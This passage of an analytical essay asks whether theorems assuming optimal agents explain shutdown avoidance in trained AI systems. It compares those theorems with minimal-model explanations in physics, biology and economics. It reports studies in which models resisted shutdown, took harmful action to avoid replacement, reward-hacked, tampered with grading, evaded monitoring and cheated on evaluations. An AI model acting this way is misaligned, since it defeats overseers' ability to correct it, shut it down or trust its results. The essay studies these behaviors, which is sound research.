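Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

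where α is the step size. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the optimal values with probability 1 under certain conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, rewards must be bounded, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry must also shrink at the right rate. Their sum has to be infinite, so that the agent can correct any early error, and the sum of their squares finite, so that random fluctuations die out. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … does both.

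The warehouse robot shows why the agent has to keep trying every action. Suppose all its entries start at 0 and it always takes the action with the highest entry. If it happens to comply the first time it receives the signal, the entry for complying rises toward 5 while the entry for ignoring stays at 0. It then complies every time and never tries ignoring the signal, which is worth 9, so its regret in Signal stays at 4 however long it trains.

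A neural network has no separate entry for each state. When training corrects its estimate for one state, its estimates for others change too, and convergence can fail. A standard textbook example has one weight w and two states with estimated values w and 2w. The first state leads to the second, and there are no rewards anywhere, so the right weight is 0. An update to the first state changes the weight to

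w + α × (γ × 2w − w) = w × (1 + α(2γ − 1)).

With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 2,200 times its starting value. This growth happens when training updates the first state much more often than the second.

Policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, avoid this failure, but at best they reach a policy that no small change can improve. A language model also can't try every continuation of every text even once.

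In very small worlds, trained networks can still come close to the optimum. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learning agents to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. They rewarded the agents for collecting coins efficiently and for choosing at random between shorter and longer games, and the agents learned to do both almost perfectly. A theorem about optimal policies would have described these agents' behavior well, provided it used the reward they were trained on.

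Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove a different kind of guarantee. They compare how much value an agent's actions lose in deployment with how much they lost in training, and bound the difference. One part of their bound grows with the difference between the training and deployment environments. The other depends on the learning algorithm and includes the term

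3H² × √( ln(4H/δ) / (2T) ),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, T is the number of training episodes, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If each reward is at most 1 and H = 100, no policy can have a regret above 100. With δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 64 after a million episodes, and it takes about four billion to bring it down to 1. Another term doesn't shrink with more training at all. The bound is therefore too loose to certify that the engineer's robot is nearly optimal. Qian and colleagues use it mainly to predict what helps and what hurts. In two small standard environments, they confirmed that a change of environment makes an agent's choices worse and that varying the environment during training makes them better.

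### Goals compatible with training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) predict how a trained agent will behave in states it did not visit during training. They assume that the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions are optimal in all the states it visited during training. In their example, the video game CoinRun, the coin lay at the end of every training level, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level". When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

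Suppose the agent arrives in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. Shutting down leads to a terminal state, which gives its reward once. Some of the other states within reach are recurrent, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted. The argument then has four steps:

1. If shutting down is optimal, the terminal state's reward is at least V times the recurrent state's reward.
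2. For a high enough γ, V is above 1. No reward is negative, so the terminal state must have the larger reward.
3. If we swap the two rewards, the recurrent state gives the larger reward V times over, and shutting down is no longer optimal.
4. Training visited neither state, so the goal with swapped rewards fits the training just as well and is also in the set.

If there are n such recurrent states, each goal that favors shutdown has n counterparts that favor avoiding it, by the same counting argument that applies to any retargetable rule. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal from the set uniformly at random, so the agent avoids shutdown with probability at least n/(n + 1).

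For example, a robot with γ = 0.9 can switch off or go to one of three bays and stay there, all of them new to it. Because it stays, a bay's reward counts V = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times, while the reward for Off counts once. A goal that gives Off a reward of 12 and the bays rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 therefore favors shutdown by 12 to 10. Swapping the 12 with any bay's reward makes that bay worth 120 and Off worth at most 1. With three such swaps, one for each bay, the robot avoids shutdown with probability at least 75%.

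The actual probability can be much higher. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, Off needs more than V times the reward of the best bay, which happens with probability 1/(4V³):

| γ | V | Chance that the robot shuts down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.025% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.000025% |

These probabilities are low because a bay gives a reward at every step, while Off gives one only once. If Off also gave a reward at every step, the robot would shut down 25% of the time at any γ. The low probabilities also depend on excluding negative rewards. With rewards uniform between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot shuts down 12.6% of the time, because in one case in eight every bay has a negative reward and shutting down stops these from accumulating.

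Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. The engineer's warehouse violates this assumption, since her robot can go from Signal to Working, where it spent its training. Suppose the robot has learned that each step of work is worth 1. Ignoring the signal is then worth 9, and the only free parameter is the reward its learned goal gives to complying. If that reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the robot never complies, and if it is uniform between 0 and 20, the robot complies 55% of the time. The result depends on the range, which she can't determine by counting swapped rewards.

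In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects to the assumption that all training-compatible goals are equally likely, much as he objected to counting permuted goals. Here he also cites evidence that networks learn general features of situations and apply them in new ones.

Thorstad seems right that goals are not equally likely. But CoinRun shows that a network can also generalize from the wrong feature, and he grants that current training may include too few shutdown requests. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they want others to relax or test.

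*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) says that its result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it". This is fair, but the result also keeps some optimality, since the agent must act optimally by its learned goal in every training state and in the new one. If a robot sometimes stopped by mistake in training, for example, its learned goal would have to be one under which stopping was optimal.

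The engineer can use the value gap to relax the assumption about the new state. In the example with uniform rewards from 0 to 1, the best bay is worth 7.5 on average and Off is worth 0.5. If a goal has that gap of 7, a robot whose regret in this situation is at most 0.7 shuts down at most 10% of the time. Replacing the random choice of goal is much harder, because nobody has measured how often training produces each goal.

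### Tests of shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the best-known test of whether trained models avoid shutdown. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the group gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions said that shutdown had priority over everything else.

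At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, repeated the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version:

| Version of the test | Compliance |
| --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Model told beforehand to allow shutdown | 84% |
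| Model told that allowing shutdown comes before all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes each. (Even with no failures in 1,000 episodes, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.) Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because two of their instructions conflicted and it was unclear which took priority. In 33% of the episodes where Gemini failed to comply with the original instructions, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge. That share was 89% among the failures that remained after an advance warning.

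Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and they agree that the behavior comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task. But they point out that some of the models they tested still resisted shutdown after being told that it takes precedence. They also note that someone who searches hard enough can probably find a prompt that produces or removes almost any behavior, so they think such demonstrations, including their own, are not enough to explain what models do.

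If we take the instructions as the model's goal, the value gap fits these results fairly well. The model loses value from shutdown only while the task is unfinished, and the models resisted shutdown before finishing the task but complied afterward. But the models got that goal from the prompt, and adding a few sentences raised Gemini's compliance from 7% to 100%. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training fixes a goal and the agent carries it into every new situation, so their model doesn't predict this.

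In the discussion below the post, one of the investigators called the behavior narrow instrumental convergence, meaning that the model avoids shutdown only because shutdown would interrupt its current task. A critic answered that a model doesn't need a lasting goal to be dangerous, because it will resist just as regularly if it works out in every session that shutdown would hinder its task. The investigator thought the difference between a lasting goal and one set in each session mattered a great deal, because developers who can set a model's goal in each session can also set a rule that overrides it.

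Another participant brought up an experiment that fits the task-completion explanation less well. Anthropic gave models no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same goals, and most of them still took harmful action to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and distrust of the setup.

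### Instrumental goals over the course of training

Tests of finished models can't show whether reinforcement learning made them more inclined to seek power or avoid shutdown. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead compares 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released versions from many stages of training. The developers first trained it to imitate examples, then to prefer better answers to worse ones, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Each version attempted the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark by Yufei He and colleagues that covers behavior such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted conduct. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed reasoning of this kind.

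| Stage of training | Responses with such reasoning | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 28–50% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22–43% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9–25% |
| Final version | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe such reasoning as rising early in reinforcement learning and then falling. The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the rise. Between the imitation stage and the final version, 13 tasks stopped producing such reasoning and 3 started. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. The rise mostly came before reinforcement learning began, since the rate was 38.2% both after preference training and at step 50. The rate peaked at step 200, but it was 34.2% and 38.2%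 at the neighboring steps, so the peak may be partly noise.

The measurements are also rough. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of responses from the final version but only 55% of those from step 200, which is little better than chance. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If later versions reason longer and more often run out of space before answering, the cutoff could lower their rate.

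The fall contradicts the expectation that instrumental reasoning increases as a model gets better at earning reward. But math problems seldom reward a model for staying switched on or acquiring resources, so this training probably contained little or no value gap for the model to learn from. The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces instrumental reasoning, but it barely tests what happens when such reasoning earns more reward. Alparslan and colleagues also point out that text containing such reasoning doesn't establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

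### Models that seek reward

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 environments that they knew allowed reward hacking, which means getting reward without doing the task as intended. The model learned to do so. In simulated tests, it then broke security rules to obtain answers, interfered with its own grading, and tried to get around monitoring. Before this training, the model never made unauthorized attacks in those simulations.

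The trained model's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. When a test had no clear grader, or no bad behavior that would earn a high reward, the model acted as its developers intended. Qi, Wright and colleagues conclude that it seeks reward within the current episode. They found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or get reward in later episodes.

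This experiment comes closest to showing the predicted behavior for the predicted reason. Cohen argued that an advanced agent would learn where its reward comes from and interfere there, and the model did interfere. Turner predicted that models would not seek reward for its own sake unless something in training specifically encouraged it, and training in 80 hackable environments plausibly did encourage it. The experiment also separates seeking reward from avoiding shutdown. The optimal warehouse robot ignores the signal only because it values later rewards, and with γ = 0.5 it complies, so an agent that values nothing after the current episode has much less reason to protect itself.

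The evidence comes from one model in environments chosen to be exploitable. Qi, Wright and colleagues think it plausibly shows what training would produce without the company's usual efforts to prevent reward hacking.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) presents evidence that rewards alone don't determine how a model generalizes. In its experiments, misalignment rose when models began to hack their rewards and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. But some models were trained with prompts that presented hacking as acceptable, and they scored about as low on misalignment as the models that never learned to hack. If training picked a goal at random for situations it didn't cover, the wording of the training prompts should have made no difference in those situations. The researchers also tried to instill the belief that hacking was acceptable beforehand, by training on synthetic documents.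 The models then expressed the belief much more often, but this did not prevent the misalignment.

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure how close a system is to optimal. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In a report that OpenAI had to approve before publication, METR said it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure.

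An agent that cheats successfully has low regret when measured by the score, but high regret when measured by the task its developers intended. So the engineer has to specify a reward function before she can talk about her robot's regret. We can't tell from METR's cheating rate why the model cheats. It may be pursuing a high score, or repeating particular shortcuts that worked in training.

### Systematic and random errors

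A planner with the wrong goal should fail in the same way every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models. They divided a model's error into bias, the part that remains when one averages over repeated attempts, and variance, the part that differs from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance.

They define incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same total error of 9, but all of it is variance because its answers average 10, so its incoherence is 1.

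Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming, and attitudes relevant to safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors (their incoherence). Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were again more incoherent, though about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

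They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The larger networks had learned which point to move toward better than they had learned to move toward it consistently. In a separate test with o4-mini, averaging E attempts at a question reduced the variance by a factor of about E but did not change the bias. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

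Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced systems will more often resemble industrial accidents than a planner's pursuit of a bad goal. The data support this less firmly than the wording suggests, because incoherence is measured as the share of error that comes from variance. If a model's squared bias falls from 90 to 3 and its variance from 10 to 7, its incoherence rises from 10% to 70%, even though both kinds of error have fallen.

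They also argue that exact optimizers make up a vanishingly small share of the systems a network could be. This argument has the same weakness as Krakovna and Kramar's random choice of goal, because training doesn't pick systems at random. It also covers only exact optimizers, while the engineer would be content with a result about nearly optimal ones.

The tasks in the study had well-defined right answers, and Hägele and colleagues expect systematic errors to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. Qi, Wright and colleagues rewarded the wrong thing on purpose, and their model took long series of steps toward a high score, so the two studies are compatible. Random errors matter to the engineer because they limit how long her robot can carry out a plan, including a plan to avoid being switched off.

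### Why a match in behavior is not enough

Suppose the engineer's robot has ignored the signal in 95 of 100 tests. This matches the theorem's prediction for an optimal robot, but it doesn't show that her robot is nearly optimal. The robot might plan ahead to maximize the reward she specified, follow an instruction to finish its deliveries, treat the signal as a drill, or never have learned to react to it at all. If each of these would lead it to ignore the signal 95% of the time, her tests don't favor any of the four explanations, however many she runs.

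She can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Planner | Instruction follower | Robot that suspects a drill | Robot that never learned to react |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reward for complying rises from 5 to 10, and the robot knows it | Complies | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| New instructions put the signal ahead of deliveries | Ignores | Complies | Ignores | Ignores |
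| The robot learns that the signal is real | Ignores | Ignores | Complies | Ignores |

Real changes seldom alter only one thing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini that shutdown came first, they clarified which instruction had priority, but they also made it less plausible that the real puzzle was to get around the shutdown. Their result is therefore consistent with both the second robot and the third. Qi, Wright and colleagues could attribute their model's behavior to reward more confidently because the behavior disappeared when they tested the model in settings with no clear grader.

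Measurement can therefore replace the optimality assumption only if the engineer looks at how the errors change between settings. She wanted the theorem for situations she hasn't tested, and the four robots behave differently in those situations. If she relies on the theorem and raises the reward for complying to 10, she fixes the first robot, but the other three still ignore the signal.

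## Judging whether optimality explains something that detailed models cannot

Suppose a hundred teams each train a warehouse robot with their own networks and methods, and ninety of the robots ignore the shutdown signal. With enough effort, an engineer could explain each robot's choice separately by tracing it through the robot's network, but she might still wonder why robots that work so differently all do the same thing. A theorist could tell her that ignoring the signal is optimal and that training pushes systems toward the optimum. If that is the best explanation of the pattern, she has a reason to keep a model that assumes optimal behavior, even though no robot fits it exactly.

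Needing optimality to explain a pattern is different from needing it to predict or prove something. Batterman's claim about the breaking drop concerns only explanation. An assumption is ineliminable for prediction if nobody can forecast the behavior without it. Optimality often isn't ineliminable in this sense, because the bound from the value gap covers any robot with low enough regret. An assumption is ineliminable for a proof if the theorem is false without it. For example, the theorem that a robot never loses by deferring to a human requires a human who never errs. This is a reason to be careful with the theorem, not to assume that humans are perfect.

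### Minimal models of fluids and families

Batterman and Rice developed this idea in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). McKenna's *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* (2021) summarizes and defends that paper. Batterman and Rice think that when a model is a caricature, the features it shares with its target, such as the same causes, can't fully account for why it explains. Many philosophers hold that such shared features are why models explain.

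Their main example is the lattice gas, the grid of point particles that Rice calls a holistic distortion. Averaged over many particles, the model reproduces how a real fluid flows through a pipe. The fluid moves fastest in the center and slows toward the wall along a parabola, so halfway to the wall it moves at 75% of its central speed. Water and oil both do this when they flow smoothly, although their molecules have little in common with each other and even less with points on a grid.

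Batterman and Rice say that an explanation of such a pattern has to answer three questions:

1. Why are the features that these systems share necessary for the behavior?
2. Why do all their other details make no difference?
3. Why do such different systems share those features?

For fluids, they answer with renormalization, in which physicists repeatedly average over blocks of particles. Systems that end up at the same fixed point, where further averaging changes nothing, form a universality class. Whatever the averaging removes was irrelevant to the large-scale flow. The three features that remain are that particles affect only their neighbors, collisions conserve quantities such as momentum, and the grid has enough symmetry. The lattice gas has all three, which is why physicists can use it to study real fluids.

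Batterman and Rice's other case, from biology, is R. A. Fisher's 1930 explanation of why so many species have about as many males as females. Every child has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many children in total as the females. If 40 males and 60 females produce 120 children, each male has three on average and each female two. Parents who had sons therefore get more grandchildren, and a heritable tendency to have sons spreads until males are no longer rarer.

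If a daughter needs twice as much food and care as a son, the same reasoning leads to two sons for every daughter. Fisher's general result is that parents as a whole devote equal resources to the two sexes. This requires that parents can trade off sons against daughters at a fixed rate, and Batterman and Rice use this condition to define the universality class. It doesn't matter whether the species is a bird or a mammal, or which genes influence the ratio.

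Biologists also know which cases fall outside the class. In some wasps, sons mate where they hatch and compete mainly with their own brothers, so a mother gains little from extra sons. In the simplest model of this, by W. D. Hamilton, the best share of sons is (n − 1)/2n when n mothers lay eggs in the same place, which is 25% for two mothers and 45% for ten.

In Fisher's model, once the sexes are equally common and take equal resources to raise, a son and a daughter bring the same expected number of grandchildren. The value gap is then zero for any mix of sons and daughters, including all sons. The model therefore explains the sex ratio in the population but doesn't predict the ratio in a single family, whereas the engineer mostly wants to know about a single robot.

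### Lange's objections

In 2015, the philosopher Marc Lange raised three objections to Batterman and Rice, one of which concerns asymmetry. If the lattice gas explains the behavior of water because both belong to the same class, then water should explain the behavior of the lattice gas equally well, but scientists don't reason that way. If an optimal policy and a trained robot belong to one class, it is likewise unclear why the policy should explain the robot's behavior and not the reverse.

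McKenna replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain. They want to explain why many different systems show the same pattern, and their explanation is the demonstration that the differences between the systems are irrelevant. The lattice gas is neither the explanation nor the thing explained. This reply answers the objection, but it makes the idealized model much less important. If the same is true of AI agents, the optimal policy is just one convenient member of the class, and someone who had the demonstration could explain the pattern without giving the optimal policy any special role.

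Lange also argues that belonging to a universality class is a feature the systems share, so Batterman and Rice's account is a version of the one they reject. McKenna denies this. Lange seems to be right that membership is a shared feature, but establishing membership requires working out which differences don't matter, and this is what Batterman and Rice care about. The engineer would need to do that work whether or not membership counts as a shared feature.

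Finally, he objects that an explanation can raise further questions and still be complete. If a symmetry explains how a fluid flows, it does so even if nobody knows why the symmetry holds. McKenna responds that until someone shows why the details are irrelevant, the agreement between a caricature and a real fluid could be a coincidence, and nobody knows how far to trust it. Each point seems right for a different task. The engineer can explain why one robot ignored the signal by examining its network, without explaining why other robots did too. But to explain her robot's behavior by its resemblance to an optimal policy, she needs a reason to think the resemblance isn't accidental.

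### Organisms that are not optimal

Biologists often use optimality models for organisms that clearly aren't optimal. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene are partly protected from the disease, while people with two copies have a severe blood disorder. Suppose that people with no copy have 85% as many children as people with one, and that people with two copies have no children. It would be best if everyone had exactly one copy, but on average only half the children of two such parents do. With these numbers, the gene settles at a frequency of 13%, and only about 23% of newborns have exactly one copy.

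Angela Potochnik, a philosopher of biology, distinguishes a strong and a weak use of optimality models. In the strong use, a biologist claims that natural selection is the only important influence on a trait. In the weak use, the biologist claims only that the model correctly represents what selection contributes. For a gene that can cause a severe disease but is advantageous in a single copy, the strong use would wrongly predict that everyone has one copy. The weak use still explains why the gene remains common, even though inheritance keeps most people from having the best combination.

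In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice argues that a model can explain a phenomenon even if it misrepresents the factors that make a difference to it, as long as the model and the real systems belong to the same universality class. Potochnik's weak use requires the model to be accurate about one cause, selection. Rice instead needs evidence that the model and the organisms belong to the same class.

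The weak use is easier for the engineer to justify. Her calculation that ignoring the signal earns 4 points more than complying can correctly describe what the reward contributes to training, even though the network's starting weights and the order of its experiences also affect the result. But the reward contributes to the robot's response only if training includes the relevant choices. If the signal never sounded in training, the 4-point difference played no part in producing the response and can't explain it, even if the robot ignores the signal.

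Rice also reports a test that Lehtinen and Kuorikoski proposed for economic models. They say that the assumption of self-interest isn't important to an explanation if another assumption about behavior can replace it without changing the result. Other economists had already tried replacing it with an extreme alternative.

### Markets with random traders

Economists usually derive the outcome of a market by assuming that every trader maximizes profit or utility. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random offers. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers and sellers, and prices ran from 1 to 200. Each buyer had a private value for a unit, and each seller had a cost. The market was a double auction, in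 which traders could post offers at any time and a trade took place whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's asking price.

Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of trading program in five markets with different supply and demand. Unconstrained traders chose prices at random, even prices at which they would lose money. Constrained traders also chose at random, but buyers never bid more than what the good was worth to them, and sellers never asked less than their cost. Neither kind of program had a memory or learned anything.

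They measured allocative efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieved. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro 2009) gives the example of a small market in which buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and sellers can supply five at costs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The total gain is largest when only the three highest-valued and three lowest-cost units trade, which yields 24 − 9 = 15. If all five units trade, the gain is 30 − 25 = 5, an efficiency of 33%, even if nobody makes a loss. Efficiency depends only on which units trade, because the price of each trade only divides the gain between buyer and seller.

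The constrained random traders, whose whole strategy was one line of code, reached about 99%, the same as the students. Unconstrained traders did worse. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that could explain the result.

They eventually found the reason in the rules of the auction. A simple case shows how one rule works. Suppose a seller with no costs has one unit, one buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of other buyers value it at β, which is below 1. All the buyers bid at random between 0 and their own value, and the highest bid wins. The crowd is so large that its highest bid is almost exactly β, so the best buyer loses with probability β. Each such loss wastes 1 − β. The expected efficiency is therefore

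1 − β(1 − β),

which is never below 75%. Buyers who would waste a lot seldom win, and buyers who often win waste little. With β = 0.1, efficiency is 91%, but if the seller picked a buyer at random it would be only about 10%. Sunder reports the same floor of 75% for this kind of auction, and a floor of 81% when sellers also name random prices and both sides can keep trying.

This comes close to what Batterman and Rice ask for. The calculation does not assume maximization, and it identifies the two features that matter: the highest bid wins, and nobody bids above their value. It also shows that β can lower efficiency only by a limited amount.

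In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes. A market's organizers don't know what a unit is worth to a buyer, and have no reason to stop her from bringing more money than that. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the rule describes the traders, who accept only trades that don't hurt them. Tubaro similarly argues that these traders have some rationality, because they improve their position even though they don't try to find the best one. Both criticisms seem right. The markets here still need traders who avoid losses, as the results with unconstrained traders had already shown, even if those traders don't maximize.

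Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged. In simulated trading periods with constrained random traders, the median standard deviation of prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders. It was 1.74 for traders who used a simple model of which offers others would accept and chose the offer with the highest expected gain. So the traders' reasoning makes little difference to efficiency in these markets but a large difference to the stability of prices. These findings are compatible because the price only determines how the buyer and seller divide the gain from a trade.

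The result holds across many kinds of trader but depends on a seemingly minor rule of the double auction. In the 1993 markets, every trade canceled all outstanding offers, so traders had to make new ones. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, simulated a similar market with 200 constrained random traders. Average efficiency was 91% when trades canceled all offers. It was 50% when offers stayed in place, because each trader then had only one chance to make an offer.

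Random trading is itself an idealization. Sunder writes that he and his colleagues assumed simple agents to make the problem tractable, not to challenge the assumption of maximization. He thinks the usual equilibrium model describes where a market ends up and the random model describes how it starts, and that economists may do better using both than either alone.

### What a universality claim about agents would need

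In each of these cases, someone can say which systems belong to the class, what they have in common, and why their differences don't matter:

| Case | Class | Shared behavior | Why the differences don't matter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluids | Many particles, with local interactions that conserve momentum | Parabolic flow in a pipe | Renormalization removes them |
| Sex ratio | Populations that can exchange sons for daughters at a fixed rate and mate widely | Equal spending on each sex | Spending on the neglected sex brings more grandchildren |
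| Auctions | Traders who avoid losses, under specified rules | Most possible gains achieved | Traders who would waste the most seldom win |

For AI agents, the class would have to consist of training processes. One such class contains every run in which a policy gradient method trains a network of a certain size for a million episodes and the signal sounds in at least a tenth of them. Defining the class as "every system that training has made nearly optimal" would assume much of what the theorist wants to explain.

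The shared behavior should be measurable across systems. Trained models' errors often vary from one attempt to the next, so the engineer would look for it in averages. She might plot how often each system ignores the signal against the value gap. If every system made Boltzmann choices, a robot with β = 1 would ignore the signal 98% of the time at a gap of 4, and one with β = 0.25 would need a gap of 16 to ignore it as often. But if she multiplied each gap by the robot's own β, the results for all the robots would fall on a single curve, much as drops of water and glycerol have the same outline once physicists rescale their lengths. A robot with a blind spot would not fit the curve however she rescaled its gaps.

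Even a perfect fit would be evidence only for the systems measured. To complete the explanation, someone would have to show why the curve stays the same when the network or the training method changes.

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on retargetability is the best-known result that covers many decision rules, and it arguably supplies part of this explanation. Its proof shows why the differences between those rules don't affect the count of reward functions, so by Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's test, optimality is unimportant to the explanation. If Turner and Tadepalli are right that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, the result might extend to trained systems.

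The case against is stronger. The theorem covers a class of decision rules, and nobody has proved that developers' training methods produce rules in that class. Retargetability is also a sufficient condition but not a necessary one. A robot that never learned to react to the shutdown signal will ignore it whatever its reward function is, so retargetability can't be the shared feature that shutdown avoidance requires. Finally, the theorem establishes a count of reward functions, not a behavior that systems share.

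Thorstad's Dreamland example points to a further difference from physics. Renormalization preserves the large-scale behavior, which is how physicists know that the details it removes don't matter. But merging the nine Dreamland states back into a single Off state reverses what the robot does under most reward functions. The result depends on how finely the theorist divides the outcomes, which is the kind of detail that shouldn't affect it.

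The experiments don't show a common behavior either. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5 stopped resisting shutdown when it was instructed to allow it, but Grok 4 kept resisting under the same instruction, so the differences between the systems mattered a great deal.

Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models is a better candidate. It covers every non-randomizing agent that achieves goals with many steps often enough, however the agent was trained. But it defines these agents by what they can do, and it doesn't explain why training produces them. It also assumes far less than optimality.

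None of these results depends on optimality in the way that Batterman's explanation of a breaking drop depends on the singularity. Where a result extends to many kinds of agent, a weaker condition explains it, such as avoiding losses or achieving long goals. Someone may still find a pattern among trained systems that only the optimal model explains, but they would first have to show that the pattern exists.

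The engineer can use Gode and Sunder's method. As Ladley describes its logic, if random traders in a realistic market don't produce an effect, the market's rules alone can't be responsible for it. She can run a robot that chooses at random in her warehouse and compare it with the trained one. In the example with three loading bays, a robot that picks its destination at random continues 75% of the time, so if a trained robot does the same, she has no reason to mention optimality. A robot that chooses at random between complying with the signal and ignoring it ignores it 50% of the time. If her trained robot ignores it 95% of the time, she has to explain the difference by its training.
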